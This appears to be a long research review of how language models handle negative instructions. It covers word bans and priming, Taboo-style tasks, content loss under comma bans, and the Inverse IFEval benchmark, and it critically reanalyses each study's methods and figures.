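The first version of the paper gave a much simpler explanation. It classed 87.5% of violations as priming failures, largely because the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". That version didn't check how often the same pattern appears when the model obeys. In the corrected data, the pattern appears in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so the pattern can't explain why some bans fail.

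Several other errors affected the first version:

- The prompts lacked the chat template that the model was trained with.
- The pressure measure counted overlapping spellings more than once.
- The logit lens rescaled the last layer twice.
- The patching code reused a stored state that earlier patches had already changed.

The link between pressure and violations remained after the corrections, with a similar slope (2.27 in the first version, 2.76 in the second). The explanation of the mechanism changed much more. For example, the first version reported that attention in the last layer pushed against the word harder in failures than in successes, and the second reported the opposite.

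Better code can't fix one remaining problem. An answer counts as a failure if the word appears in it, which requires a high $P_1$. Suppose two prompts both have a pressure of 0.9, and the ban lowers the word's probability to 0.7 for one and 0.1 for the other. The first will fail and the second will succeed, so suppression will look weaker in failures (a drop of 0.2 against 0.8) whatever the cause. Rana acknowledges that part of the gap follows from the definition. Priming has the same problem at low pressure. If a word starts at 0.1 and ends up as the model's first choice, its probability has almost certainly risen.

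The priming category also counts any rise in probability, however small. Running the same prompt in a different batch changed the probabilities by a median of 0.003, and by more than 0.04 in a tenth of cases, so some of the rises may be noise. Adding any sentence can also shift the probabilities a little, and no condition banned an unrelated word for comparison, so we can't tell how much of a rise comes from naming the forbidden word.

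### Negation in other models

All of this concerns one model with 7 billion parameters. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar competition in six open-weight models. They gave the models sentences to complete, with and without a "not", rather than banning words. Some models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a ___" with "bird".

The models preferred the right completion for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" moved their preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs. When a model still preferred the wrong completion, the shift was usually too small. This resembles Rana's override failures and fits Laubrock's finding that a model can represent a negation that its answer doesn't reflect.

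The problem lies in a different place, though. Zhou and colleagues switched off attention to most of the text from a chosen layer onwards, and accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. So some late attention promotes the wrong answer in their models, while in Qwen late attention pushes against the forbidden word. They report results for the best layer in each model, which probably overstates the gain a little. The two models they studied most closely were also base models, which had not been trained to obey a ban. Both studies found opposing signals competing inside the network, but their results don't point to a shared set of components.

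Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model handles "not" when it succeeds. It might push down the excluded words, or it might represent what remains, so that "not a gas" means something like "solid". They found signs of both in the middle layers. Words that fit the negated phrase were among those promoted in more than 80% of examples, and words related to the excluded concept were among those pushed down in just over 30%. If bans work in a similar way, they should be easier to follow when there is an obvious alternative, as with "not a gas", than when there isn't, as with "the capital of France, but not Paris".

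The idea that a ban can backfire comes from psychology, where people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested this "ironic rebound" in nine open models, from the small GPT-2 to gpt-oss-20b. The prompts gave a topic, banned a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt asked for a text about farm animals, banned "sheep" and went on to discuss cows and pigs. The study measured the probability that the next token would be the forbidden word.

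In Llama 3 8B Instruct, distracting text on the same topic made the forbidden word up to 13.2 bits more probable than in the baseline, a factor of about 9,000. Text that only repeated what had come before raised it by at most 5.9 bits. In gpt-oss-20b, there was almost no effect.

The baseline makes these numbers hard to interpret. It isn't a prompt without a ban. It is the average for the same kind of prompt with the longest distracting texts:

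$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \text{mean}\left[\log_2 p(X) \mid \text{longest 5\% of distractors}\right]$$

A positive value shows that the word is more probable soon after the ban than many tokens later. The same would be true of almost any word that a text has just mentioned, with or without "do not". The measure also averages zero by definition at the longest distractors, so it can't show that a ban weakens steadily as the text gets longer. Mann and colleagues defined a second measure that compares each prompt with a matched one without the ban, but their main results use the first. They measured only probabilities, and a word can become thousands of times more likely and still almost never appear. Several of the nine models are base models.

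The researchers also switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. The model has more than 1,000 of these heads, which are the parallel units that make up each attention layer. About 27% of them raised the forbidden word's probability, 30% lowered it and the rest had little effect. Typically 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and the strongest were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. These layers are earlier than the ones involved in Qwen's late-layer effects, but the models, prompts and measures all differ.

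Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested the white-bear idea by comparing prompts that ban a concept with prompts that request it or don't mention it. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and added one of several sentences: include a white bear, do not mention one, or do not mention flowers. They trained probes to detect the concept in the model's activations. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the bear, weaker when it banned the bear and much weaker when it didn't mention bears at all. So a ban does activate the concept, but less than a request does. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that they did not find the full white-bear effect.

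### Taboo, where the model can find another way

Each of Rana's prompts has only one suitable answer, a single word, and the rule forbids that word. Taboo is easier because a player can describe the target in other words, so a good answer that follows the rules nearly always exists.

*Don't Say It!* used 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. The descriptions could not include the forbidden words or any word with the same root. The table shows the share of descriptions that complied.

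| Model | Words not mentioned | Words listed and banned | Tokens masked from the start | Words blocked as they appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The instruction worked much better here than in Rana's experiment. It cut the share of Gemma's descriptions containing an exact forbidden word from 52.1% to 2.6%, a 95% reduction, compared with a reduction of roughly half in Rana's high-pressure prompts. The comparison is loose because the models and languages differ, but it fits the idea that a ban is easier to obey when the model has something else to write.

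Reasoning appears to help gpt-oss-20b a great deal under the written ban, but a difference in settings makes this result harder to interpret. The researchers applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, only when reasoning was on. Common implementations of this penalty also count tokens in the prompt, which contained the forbidden words. If this one did too, the penalty acted as mild masking and accounts for some of the 25-point gap. The runs without reasoning aren't a neutral baseline either, because the researchers forced gpt-oss-20b to skip a step it was trained to take.

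Human players showed a similar gap. Their spontaneous spoken descriptions followed the strict rule 82.1% of the time, and their carefully written ones 97.5%. Nearly all their slips involved a related form of a forbidden word, not the word itself.

Leaks of the target word were most common with reasoning off. In that setting, gpt-oss-20b gave the word away in 17.5% of its descriptions under either kind of blocking, compared with 3.1% under the written ban. The written ban didn't mention the target word, but it seems to have made the model more careful about the game as a whole. A block only removes certain words, so the model moves to the next most likely ones, which in Taboo may include the answer.

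The researchers also tried to suppress the forbidden ideas inside Gemma without naming them in the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to find the feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word. They then pushed the model's activations away from those features as it wrote. Compliance rose from 34.0% to only 55.7%, and about 45% of the steered descriptions that human players saw had switched away from Italian. Naming the words in a plain instruction was far more effective and did less damage.

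### Should a prompt name the forbidden item?

Negative instructions are common. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts found in software, reports that roughly 31% of the prompts contain at least one. Model developers often advise against relying on negative instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do", and suggests replacing a ban on markdown with a request for flowing prose paragraphs. OpenAI recommends adding what the model should do "instead of just saying what not to do", so the prompt can still include the ban.

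Neither company presents data for this advice, and Anthropic doesn't follow it strictly. Sample prompts in the same guide contain "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "Do not use LaTeX". One of its examples improves a ban on ellipses by explaining that a speech program will read the answer aloud, but the improved version still forbids them by name.

The advice is to avoid naming the forbidden item and to provide an alternative. Rana recommends the first because of the priming failures, and suggests banning a category, such as cities, or describing the word indirectly, but didn't test any of these phrasings.

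Ramnauth and Scassellati came closer to testing this. They banned "white bear" in one condition and any mention of "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" in another. Compared with prompts that had no ban, both versions moved the outputs towards the forbidden concept by the same small amount, 0.012 on a measure of similarity in meaning, so avoiding the name didn't help on this measure.

They also report that the forbidden terms appeared in none of the outputs under either ban, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention the concept. The zero may not be reliable, because they excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analysis of the ban conditions. Even if it's accurate, the 10% base rate means the terms were already uncommon, so the bans had little to prevent.

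Other evidence suggests that banning a word by name can work well. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in the companion's replies, where the rule applied, than in its self-descriptions, where it didn't. The two kinds of text had different prompts and purposes, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The same instructions banned ellipses by name, and 13.0% of one kind of reply still contained them, but there is no base rate for comparison.

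So the case against naming the forbidden item is weak. In Taboo, naming the words prevented most violations, and the one comparison between bans that name the item and bans that describe it found no difference. The case for adding an alternative is more plausible, because it gives the model something else to make probable, but none of these studies measured its effect separately. A direct test would compare a ban alone, an alternative alone and both together on the same prompts.

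### What this suggests for a habitual tag

No one seems to have measured a pressure curve for a tag, so applying Rana's account to tags is an inference. A tag that a model prints in most of its answers has a high base rate. If bans on tags work like bans on words, the model should often violate a ban on that tag and rarely violate a ban on an unfamiliar one, even though the two instructions are equally simple.

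The pressure account could be tested on Du and colleagues' model, which validly wrapped 10.8% of its answers before reinforcement learning and 98.3% after. If you put these shares into Rana's curve in place of $P_0$, the predicted violation rate under a ban on the wrappers rises from about 7% to about 44%. The exact rates are unreliable because the curve comes from a larger model and from one-word answers, but the ban should still fail more often after the training than before it. If the violation rate stayed flat, the pressure account would be wrong for tags.

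Research on code gives some indirect support. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models programming tasks with six rules each. Some rules went against how Tang expected a model to write the program, such as a ban on a familiar library. Models followed the conventional rules more than 99% of the time and the unconventional ones about 9 percentage points less often on average. They broke some rules about styling web pages every time, but in a separate set of tasks without styling, they failed 8.3% of the checks on unconventional rules. Compressing the rules into short labels instead of writing them out in full made no detectable difference. However, Tang chose the unconventional rules by judgement and didn't measure how often the models would have broken them without an instruction.

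A tag ban may be easier to follow than Rana's word bans. Leaving out `<answer>` doesn't make the answer wrong, so the model never has to choose between following the rule and answering correctly. In that respect the task is more like Taboo, where Gemma obeyed most of the time despite a high base rate.

Other differences could make the tag ban harder to follow. Rana's model has to get one word right, immediately after reading the rule. A model that works through a mathematics problem may write hundreds of tokens before it has to apply the ban, at the place where the tag usually goes. By then, most of the recent text is the model's own working, which is the kind of text that came before a tag in training.

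## A ban on commas: obeying the rule and losing the content

A model can obey a ban and still give the user a worse answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues asked models ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work, and added rules like "Do not use any commas in your response." Without the comma ban, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers averaged 685 tokens. With it, the model avoided commas in 99.2% of its answers, but their average length fell to 297 tokens.

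### Eight bans on forty questions

The 40 questions asked for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail. The researchers added one of eight bans to each:

- commas
- colons
- semicolons
- bullet points and other lists
- the word "the"
- five linking words, such as "however"
- commas and colons together
- commas and lists together

They tested seven instruction-tuned models, and studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B most closely.

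Llama obeyed the bans 93.7% of the time on average and Qwen 95.6%. The main exception was the colon ban, which Llama obeyed only 65.8% of the time because it habitually writes headings such as "Step 1:". Yet it obeyed the ban on commas and colons together 98.3% of the time. The comma ban seems to make it write plain paragraphs without such headings.

To measure content, a judge model read the free answer and the answer under the ban side by side, in random order. It scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, and the researchers reported the relative change in the average score:

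$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{ban}} - \bar{c}_{\text{free}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{free}}}$$

Llama's answers averaged 6.75 without commas and 9.25 without the ban, a loss of 27%. Over all eight bans, the loss ranged from 14% for Mistral to 48% for Qwen, depending partly on the judge. The closed model GPT-4o-mini lost 31%, and the judge preferred its free answer in 99.1% of pairs. The researchers call this constraint-induced response collapse. They found similar losses on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, except in Llama's mathematics answers, which were already short.

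The study also compares Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers conclude that training larger models doesn't solve the problem, and that models with better free answers tend to lose more. However, the two Llamas come from different releases, so size may not be the only relevant difference. A model with better free answers can also lose more on this measure because it starts with a higher score.

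### Lost content or lost length?

Judge models tend to favour long answers, so a short answer might score badly even if it contained the same information. To check this, the researchers had a model split each free answer into factual claims, usually 8 to 15, and look for each claim, in any wording, in the answer written under the ban. Only 49.8% of the claims survived, while the answers kept 49.0% of their length. If the models had been compressing their answers, they would have kept more of the claims than of the words.

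The 49.8% figure probably overstates the loss. The models sample their tokens, so two answers to the same question would contain different claims even without a ban, and the researchers didn't measure how different. Under the bullet ban, Llama and Mistral wrote 92% to 105% of their usual length, but only about 59% of the original claims appeared, so other claims had presumably replaced many of the missing ones. If a second answer written without a ban also contained about 60% of the first one's claims, the other bans lowered that share by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, not 50.

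Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering also compared pairs of answers, without knowing which one had been written under a ban. They rated the banned versions 16% to 44% lower on information (such as coverage, depth and helpfulness) and 7% to 29% lower on conciseness and readability, so they were objecting to more than the style. But they could probably often guess which answer was which, because text without "the" reads strangely. They had also been told that a short response that says little is "empty, not concise", which discouraged them from rewarding brevity. The banned answers did lose content, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how it is measured.

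### Answering first and editing afterwards

One explanation is that the models can't write a full answer without commas. The researchers tested this with ten questions and two bans. In the two-pass version, the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban. The table shows how much of the free answer's length remained.

| Ban | Llama, one pass | Llama, two passes | Qwen, one pass | Qwen, two passes | Mistral, one pass | Mistral, two passes |
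|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 51% | 100% | 9% | 40% | 46% | 86% |
| "The" | 46% | 92% | 16% | 79% | 57% | 95% |
| Both bans, average | 49% | 96% | 13% | 59% | 52% | 91% |

In one example, Qwen wrote 402 words about vaccines without a ban, but only 55 when the prompt banned "the". When it rewrote the 402-word answer without "the", it used 323 words and kept the same seven steps. Qwen could therefore write a detailed answer without "the", and the researchers attribute the lost content to planning, not ability. Commas were harder for Qwen to avoid, and some of its comma-free rewrites had four words or fewer.

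The test has two weaknesses. It measured only length, so a rewrite that kept its commas would count as a full recovery. The rewrite prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt lacked. The models might have been able to write a full answer in one pass if asked. A fairer comparison would add "answer as fully as you normally would" to the one-pass prompt.

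The researchers also asked whether long comma-free text is too improbable for a language model to write. They measured its perplexity under the matching base model, $e^{L/N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the response and $L$ is the pretraining loss summed over those tokens, with the question as context. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the base model. For Llama, the rewritten answers scored 2.0, close to the free answers' 1.8. For Qwen, they scored 5.1, against 2.0 for the free answers, which fits its poorer recovery.

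The researchers report that the short one-pass answers weren't more predictable than the long rewrites, and they regard this as strong evidence. The finding holds for Llama and Qwen but not for Mistral, whose short answers were more predictable, scoring 2.2 against 2.8 for the rewrites. The comparison also puts short answers at a disadvantage, because the first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict and make up a larger share of a short text. The result does suggest that, at least for Llama, the required text isn't very unusual, though the instruction may be.

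### Blocked tokens or a hint to be brief?

The researchers think that tuned models learn a few templates for good answers, and that when a ban blocks tokens those templates use, the model falls back on a minimal answer. But some of their results fit better with the model treating a rule about form as a sign that the user wants something short and plain.

The ban on lists includes a positive instruction: "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs." Adding it to the comma ban made the loss *smaller* in all four models with detailed results:

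| Model (GPT-4o as judge) | Commas banned | Commas and lists banned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −31.0% | −26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −71.0% | −51.0% |
| Mistral 7B | −23.5% | −10.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −42.1% | −26.7% |

If blocked tokens caused the loss, two bans should do at least as much harm as one. The extra sentence may have helped by describing the answer the user wanted, which Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend doing. This is weak evidence, because the same pair of sentences also forbids lists.

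Banning semicolons also caused losses of between 13% and 42% in the three open models, even though semicolons are uncommon in explanatory prose and a ban on them should block very little.

The researchers also tried rules that companies might actually use. One banned opening phrases such as "Great question!" Under that rule, Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and lost 40.4% of their comprehensiveness. The researchers suggest that the opening phrase triggers the detailed answer. But without the rule, Qwen's answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by", so at least in that example there was no such phrase to block. A ban on pleasantries may also imply that the user wants a short answer. A request for a professional tone, which doesn't specify length, reduced comprehensiveness by 12% to 20% for Llama and Qwen.

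Experiments that block words in the decoder, without telling the model, help separate the two explanations. In the Taboo games of *Don't Say It!*, a judge model's ten best guesses included the target word for 17.0% of Gemma's descriptions when software blocked forbidden words as they appeared, and for 11.3% when the prompt banned them. The researchers suggest that instructed models become "overly cautious". In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked the model's preferred token whenever the model was about to start a new word. This made outputs about 1.4 times longer on school mathematics problems, although some of the extra text may be repetition, so blocking tokens evidently doesn't have to shorten an answer. A direct test would mask every token containing a comma, without mentioning commas in the prompt, and check whether the answers stay long.

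### Predicting the length before the first word

If the model settles on a short answer when it reads the ban, its internal state should show this before it writes anything. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answer's length from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They used 120 prompts, made up of the 40 questions with no ban, a comma ban and a ban on "the". The measure of success is

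$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true length, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average length. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The best probes reached 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen, the same order as the severity of the collapse. The researchers take this as evidence that the models plan the collapse in advance.

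A probe could do this well by detecting only that the prompt contains a ban. Suppose the 40 free answers average 400 words, the 80 answers under a ban average 50, and lengths within each group have a standard deviation of 60. A probe that detects only the ban and predicts the group's average gets an $R^2$ of 0.88. If the banned answers average 200 words, it gets 0.71. So $R^2$ would rise with the severity of the collapse even if the probe detected nothing else about the coming answer. Qwen's probe already reached 0.77 at the first layer tested, where the model has done little processing. To show planning, the probe would have to predict which answers are longer among prompts with the same ban.

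Probes on the base models of Llama and Qwen did worse than guessing the average ($R^2$ of −4.04 and −0.59), which the researchers attribute to the absence of tuning. But they trained these probes on only 30 samples, and Qwen's base model wrote about as much with a ban (153 words) as without one (156), so the ban caused little variation for its probe to predict.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave base models example answers with a clear end marker. Their probes' predictions of response length did correlate with the true lengths, though more weakly than in tuned models. Tuning seems to strengthen information about length that base models already have. Neither study shows that the model uses this information to decide how much to write.

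### Does instruction tuning cause the loss?

The researchers' main conclusion is that instruction tuning creates the fragility. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Tuned models give much thinner answers under trivial bans.
2. The same models can write fuller answers that obey the bans.
3. Base models from the same families show no systematic loss under the same bans.
4. So tuning caused the loss, by tying the models' abilities to a narrow set of templates.

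Most of the evidence comes from the comparison with base models. The table shows how much each ban changed comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Ban | Llama tuned | Llama base | Qwen tuned | Qwen base | Mistral tuned | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −31% | −18% | −71% | −2% | −24% | −8% |
| Colons | −28% | −9% | −44% | +4% | −17% | −11% |
| Semicolons | −26% | −20% | −42% | +7% | −13% | −10% |
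| Lists | −17% | +12% | −18% | +16% | −3% | −6% |
| "The" | −24% | −23% | −51% | +5% | −20% | −24% |
| Linking words | −23% | −3% | −37% | −6% | −16% | +1% |
| Commas and colons | −32% | −14% | −71% | +6% | −35% | −15% |
| Commas and lists | −27% | +17% | −51% | +28% | −11% | −16% |
| All eight | −26% | −8% | −48% | +7% | −17% | −11% |

Qwen fits the argument well. Mistral fits it much less well, because its base model loses 11% and its tuned model 17%. Llama loses about as much from a ban on "the" before tuning as after. Its base model also looks robust on average partly because it gains from the two bans that include lists. On the other six bans, the base model loses about 15% and the tuned model about 27%. Each cell has only 40 pairs, so small differences mean little, but two of the three base models do appear to have losses.

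The argument also requires the base models to have obeyed. If a model ignores a comma ban, the ban shouldn't make its answer worse. The paper reports compliance for tuned Llama and tuned Qwen, but not for any base model. Base models haven't been trained to follow requests, so they may well have ignored many of the bans. That would explain why the length of base Qwen's answers barely changed. The researchers could check this by running their comma counter on the base models' outputs.

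Another problem is that the base models' free answers averaged only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. The judge could still detect some losses from that level, since Mistral's base model fell from 6.20 to 4.72 when the prompt banned "the". But a rambling answer may have little content to lose, and a ban can even improve it by making it more focused. The judge also scored each answer relative to the one beside it, so a short answer looks worse next to a tuned model's thorough free answer than next to a base model's weak one.

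Blocking words in the decoder avoids the compliance problem. Kamijo and colleagues took the mathematics problems that each model normally solved and counted how many it still solved with its preferred word-starts blocked. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B solved 8% of them, and the tuned version solved 48%. Tuning made this model more robust, but Llama showed no such benefit at 8 billion parameters. This task differs from following a comma ban because the model is never given a rule and doesn't need to write a comprehensive answer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that tuned models generally depend on a narrow set of wordings.

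The evidence supports the narrower claim that tuning can change how a model responds to a written rule about form, and in Qwen the change is large. It doesn't show that base models would do better if they followed the rule.

### Judging one answer or two

A compliance score counts nearly all of Llama's comma-free answers as successes. Adding a quality score may not reveal the lost content either. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the bans appeared to lower quality by only 3.5% on average. When it saw the answers written with and without a ban together, the loss was 23.4%. The researchers explain that a short, accurate answer looks good when the judge can't see what is missing.

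That is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions. The single-answer judge was told to ignore formatting, and its score combined four ratings, including clarity. The side-by-side judge was told to use the full scale and to consider "structured explanation" when scoring comprehensiveness. For the bullet ban, single-answer scoring showed no loss, while side-by-side scoring showed a 12.9% loss. Llama's answers stayed close to full length under that ban, so the difference may come largely from the judges' instructions.

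Side-by-side judging has its own biases. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites research showing that side-by-side judging agrees better with human judgements but gives more weight to verbosity and tone, a bias people share. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that side-by-side judging performed significantly worse than single scoring on answers designed to mislead the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked winners between answers whose separate scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10, and its choices often changed when the comparison was repeated. Random choices can't explain why the judge preferred Llama's free answer in 97.5% of pairs, but a steady preference for longer answers could be part of the reason. So the 3.5% is probably too low and the 23.4% may be too high.

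Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started with mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks that a model had already solved. It turned five features of each successful answer, such as its length or a keyword, into rules and added them to the task. The earlier answer already satisfied these rules, so the model could in principle solve the task again by repeating that answer. Qwen 2.5 7B solved only 65.4% of the tasks again, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4%. In a separate test with required keywords, eight models obeyed more than 94% of the rules on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

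The rules don't cause all of that loss. Qi and colleagues also reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the versions with rules, but without adding rules. Qwen 2.5 7B then solved 92.7% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 86.5% when the rules were present. They call the drop from rewording negligible, but in four of the six models tested it was more than half of the total drop. Because each model was tested only on problems it had already solved, some decline was likely whenever the prompt changed. A test of a comma or tag ban therefore needs a control prompt that is reworded but contains no new rule.

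## Instructions that reverse trained habits: the Inverse IFEval benchmark

A user might ask a model to drop many habits besides its use of tags, commas and single words. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range in *Inverse IFEval*. They listed the usual features of answers in fine-tuning data, then wrote instructions that call for the opposite. The name refers to IFEval, the benchmark of verifiable constraints, whose instructions they regard as conventional. They attribute models' failures on these instructions to "cognitive inertia", a tendency to keep to trained patterns when an instruction asks for something else.

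### Eight conventions turned around

The researchers had worked with the teams that write examples for supervised fine-tuning and noticed that annotators follow a fixed ideal of a correct, readable and neatly structured answer. They analysed widely used datasets, listed such conventions and reversed them to get eight types of instruction. Specialists wrote sample questions for each type, and a question stayed in only if every reviewer approved it. Language models then generated 20 candidate questions for each combination of type and subject, which the researchers filtered with software and reviewed by hand. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English.

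| Type | Questions | Usual convention | Example of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Questions have a right answer | A multiple-choice sum whose answer, 1,520, is not among the options |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Text has no errors | Explain traffic lights in three sentences with one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | 198 | Good code has comments | Write a database export command with no comments |
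| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Give ten fitness tips with no list and no paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answers are correct | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Familiar problems have a standard method | Two people run a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
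| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Instructions stay the same | Ask about gemstones, withdraw the question, then ask how many sides a triangle has |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Reference texts are true | Answer from a passage that credits H. G. Wells with a Sherlock Holmes novel |

Some of these don't test whether a model follows an unusual rule. The model passes the multiple-choice sum by pointing out that the question is faulty, and the running problem tests careful reading. A similar item gave a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms and ended by asking for its weight. Claude 4 Opus set up equations of motion and answered 91 kilograms. That looks like a habit from solving physics problems, but the question itself was ordinary.

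### Judging the answers

Most of these answers are hard to check with a short program, so a language model judges them. To test the judge, the researchers collected two answers to each question, with scores verified by human experts. Their first judge agreed with the experts 88% of the time. They then picked the most accurate judge model for each type, adjusted how much of the prompt it saw, and added scoring explanations and examples to its instructions, after which accuracy rose to 98%.

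That figure may be slightly high, because the paper mentions no separate set of answers for the final check, and choosing the best of several judges on one set favours those that happened to do well on it. Some judges were also among the models being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, graded the deliberately incorrect answers, including its own. Still, an error rate of a few percent can't produce the gaps of 40 points or more between models.

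The criteria are sometimes debatable. One prompt asked for at least 23 high-protein foods and told the model to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, wrote a numbered list. The researchers count this as a failure to avoid lists, although a literal reader could object that numbers aren't bullet points.

### What the models scored

Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models in 2025. OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model set to high effort, scored highest in English, at 75.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B was the best open-weight model, at 64.6%. Two Qwen3 models that answer without a reasoning trace did much worse. In Chinese, the best open-weight model was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, at 70.6%. The table shows English scores in percent.

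| Type | o3-high | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 57 | 66 | 6 | 35 | 27 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 88 | 68 | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Code without comments* | 68 | 72 | 58 | 22 | 16 |
| Counter-conventional formatting* | 83 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 76 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 79 | 33 | 58 | 22 | 14 |
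| Instructional induction | 71 | 63 | 40 | 47 | 38 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 85 | 78 | 65 | 59 | 40 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82 | 76 | 69 | 52 | 46 |
| Overall | 75.7 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 40.3 | 30.4 |

The two rows with an asterisk are the other way round in the published table, which gives Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct 85% on code without comments and 22% on counter-conventional formatting. Those headings are almost certainly swapped. The overall score is an average weighted by the number of questions,

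$$\text{overall} = \frac{\sum_t n_t s_t}{\sum_t n_t},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of English questions of type $t$ and $s_t$ is the score on them. There are 99 English questions on code and 41 on formatting. With the published headings, the model's overall score would be 47.6%. With the two swapped, it is 40.3%, which is the published figure. The same correction reproduces the overall scores of o3-high and GPT-OSS-120B. The question counts themselves fit the paper's average question length, so the mistake is probably in the headings of the score table.

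The correction changes what the benchmark suggests about formatting. Bans on formatting such as bullet points were the easiest type of instruction for both Qwen Instruct models, and every model followed at least 61% of them in English, although the paper opens with an example of a model breaking one. These bans are the items most like a ban on a tag. Compliance with instructions to write code without comments varied far more, from 16% to 73%.

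Habits may well differ in strength, but the type scores are a poor measure of it. The sample code prompt also requires every variable name to be one letter followed by a number and forbids any text outside the code block, so a model could leave out all comments and still fail. The researchers didn't record how often each model writes comments when nothing forbids them, so there is no base rate to compare with the 22%.

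The first version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a score of zero on the English task of giving deliberately incorrect answers. The final version raised this to 28.7% but left the overall score at 34.4%, which is consistent with the old zero. The corrected overall score would be about 39.7%.

### Thinking and non-thinking versions

Averaged over the two languages, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 62.4% in its Thinking version and 41.8% in its Instruct version. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% and 30.9%. Alibaba released the Thinking and Instruct versions as separate models, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers could switch its reasoning on and off. It also did best with reasoning on, in both languages.

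Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning trace lets the model interpret a strange instruction, draft an answer, check it against the rule and recall relevant facts. They base this on earlier research and didn't analyse the traces in their own experiment. Their scores for some instruction types fit this explanation. Getting exactly five of ten answers wrong takes planning, and the larger Qwen model's score on deliberately incorrect answers rose from 22% without reasoning to 58% with it.

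On question correction, however, the Thinking versions did worse than the Instruct versions at both sizes and in both languages. In English, the larger model scored 35% in its Instruct version and 6% in its Thinking version. An answer from Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning on, shows how this can happen. Asked for the weight of an empty cup, it correctly worked out 75 grams, noticed that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer could teach a model to commit to one. If so, reasoning strengthens a trained habit, though nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

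### Is it inertia?

If trained habits cause the failures, compliance should fall as the habits get stronger. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the habits. They studied common fine-tuning datasets but not the training data of the models they tested. They also didn't test base models, which could have shown whether the failures appear only after tuning.

"Inverse IFEval" treats the low scores of Qwen's Instruct models as a sign that the benchmark works, since fine-tuning taught those models the conventions that the benchmark reverses. But o3 and the Thinking models also went through post-training and scored much higher. The first version of the paper attributed the problem to supervised fine-tuning, while the abstract of the final version refers more broadly to "alignment training", and the scores can't show which explanation is right.

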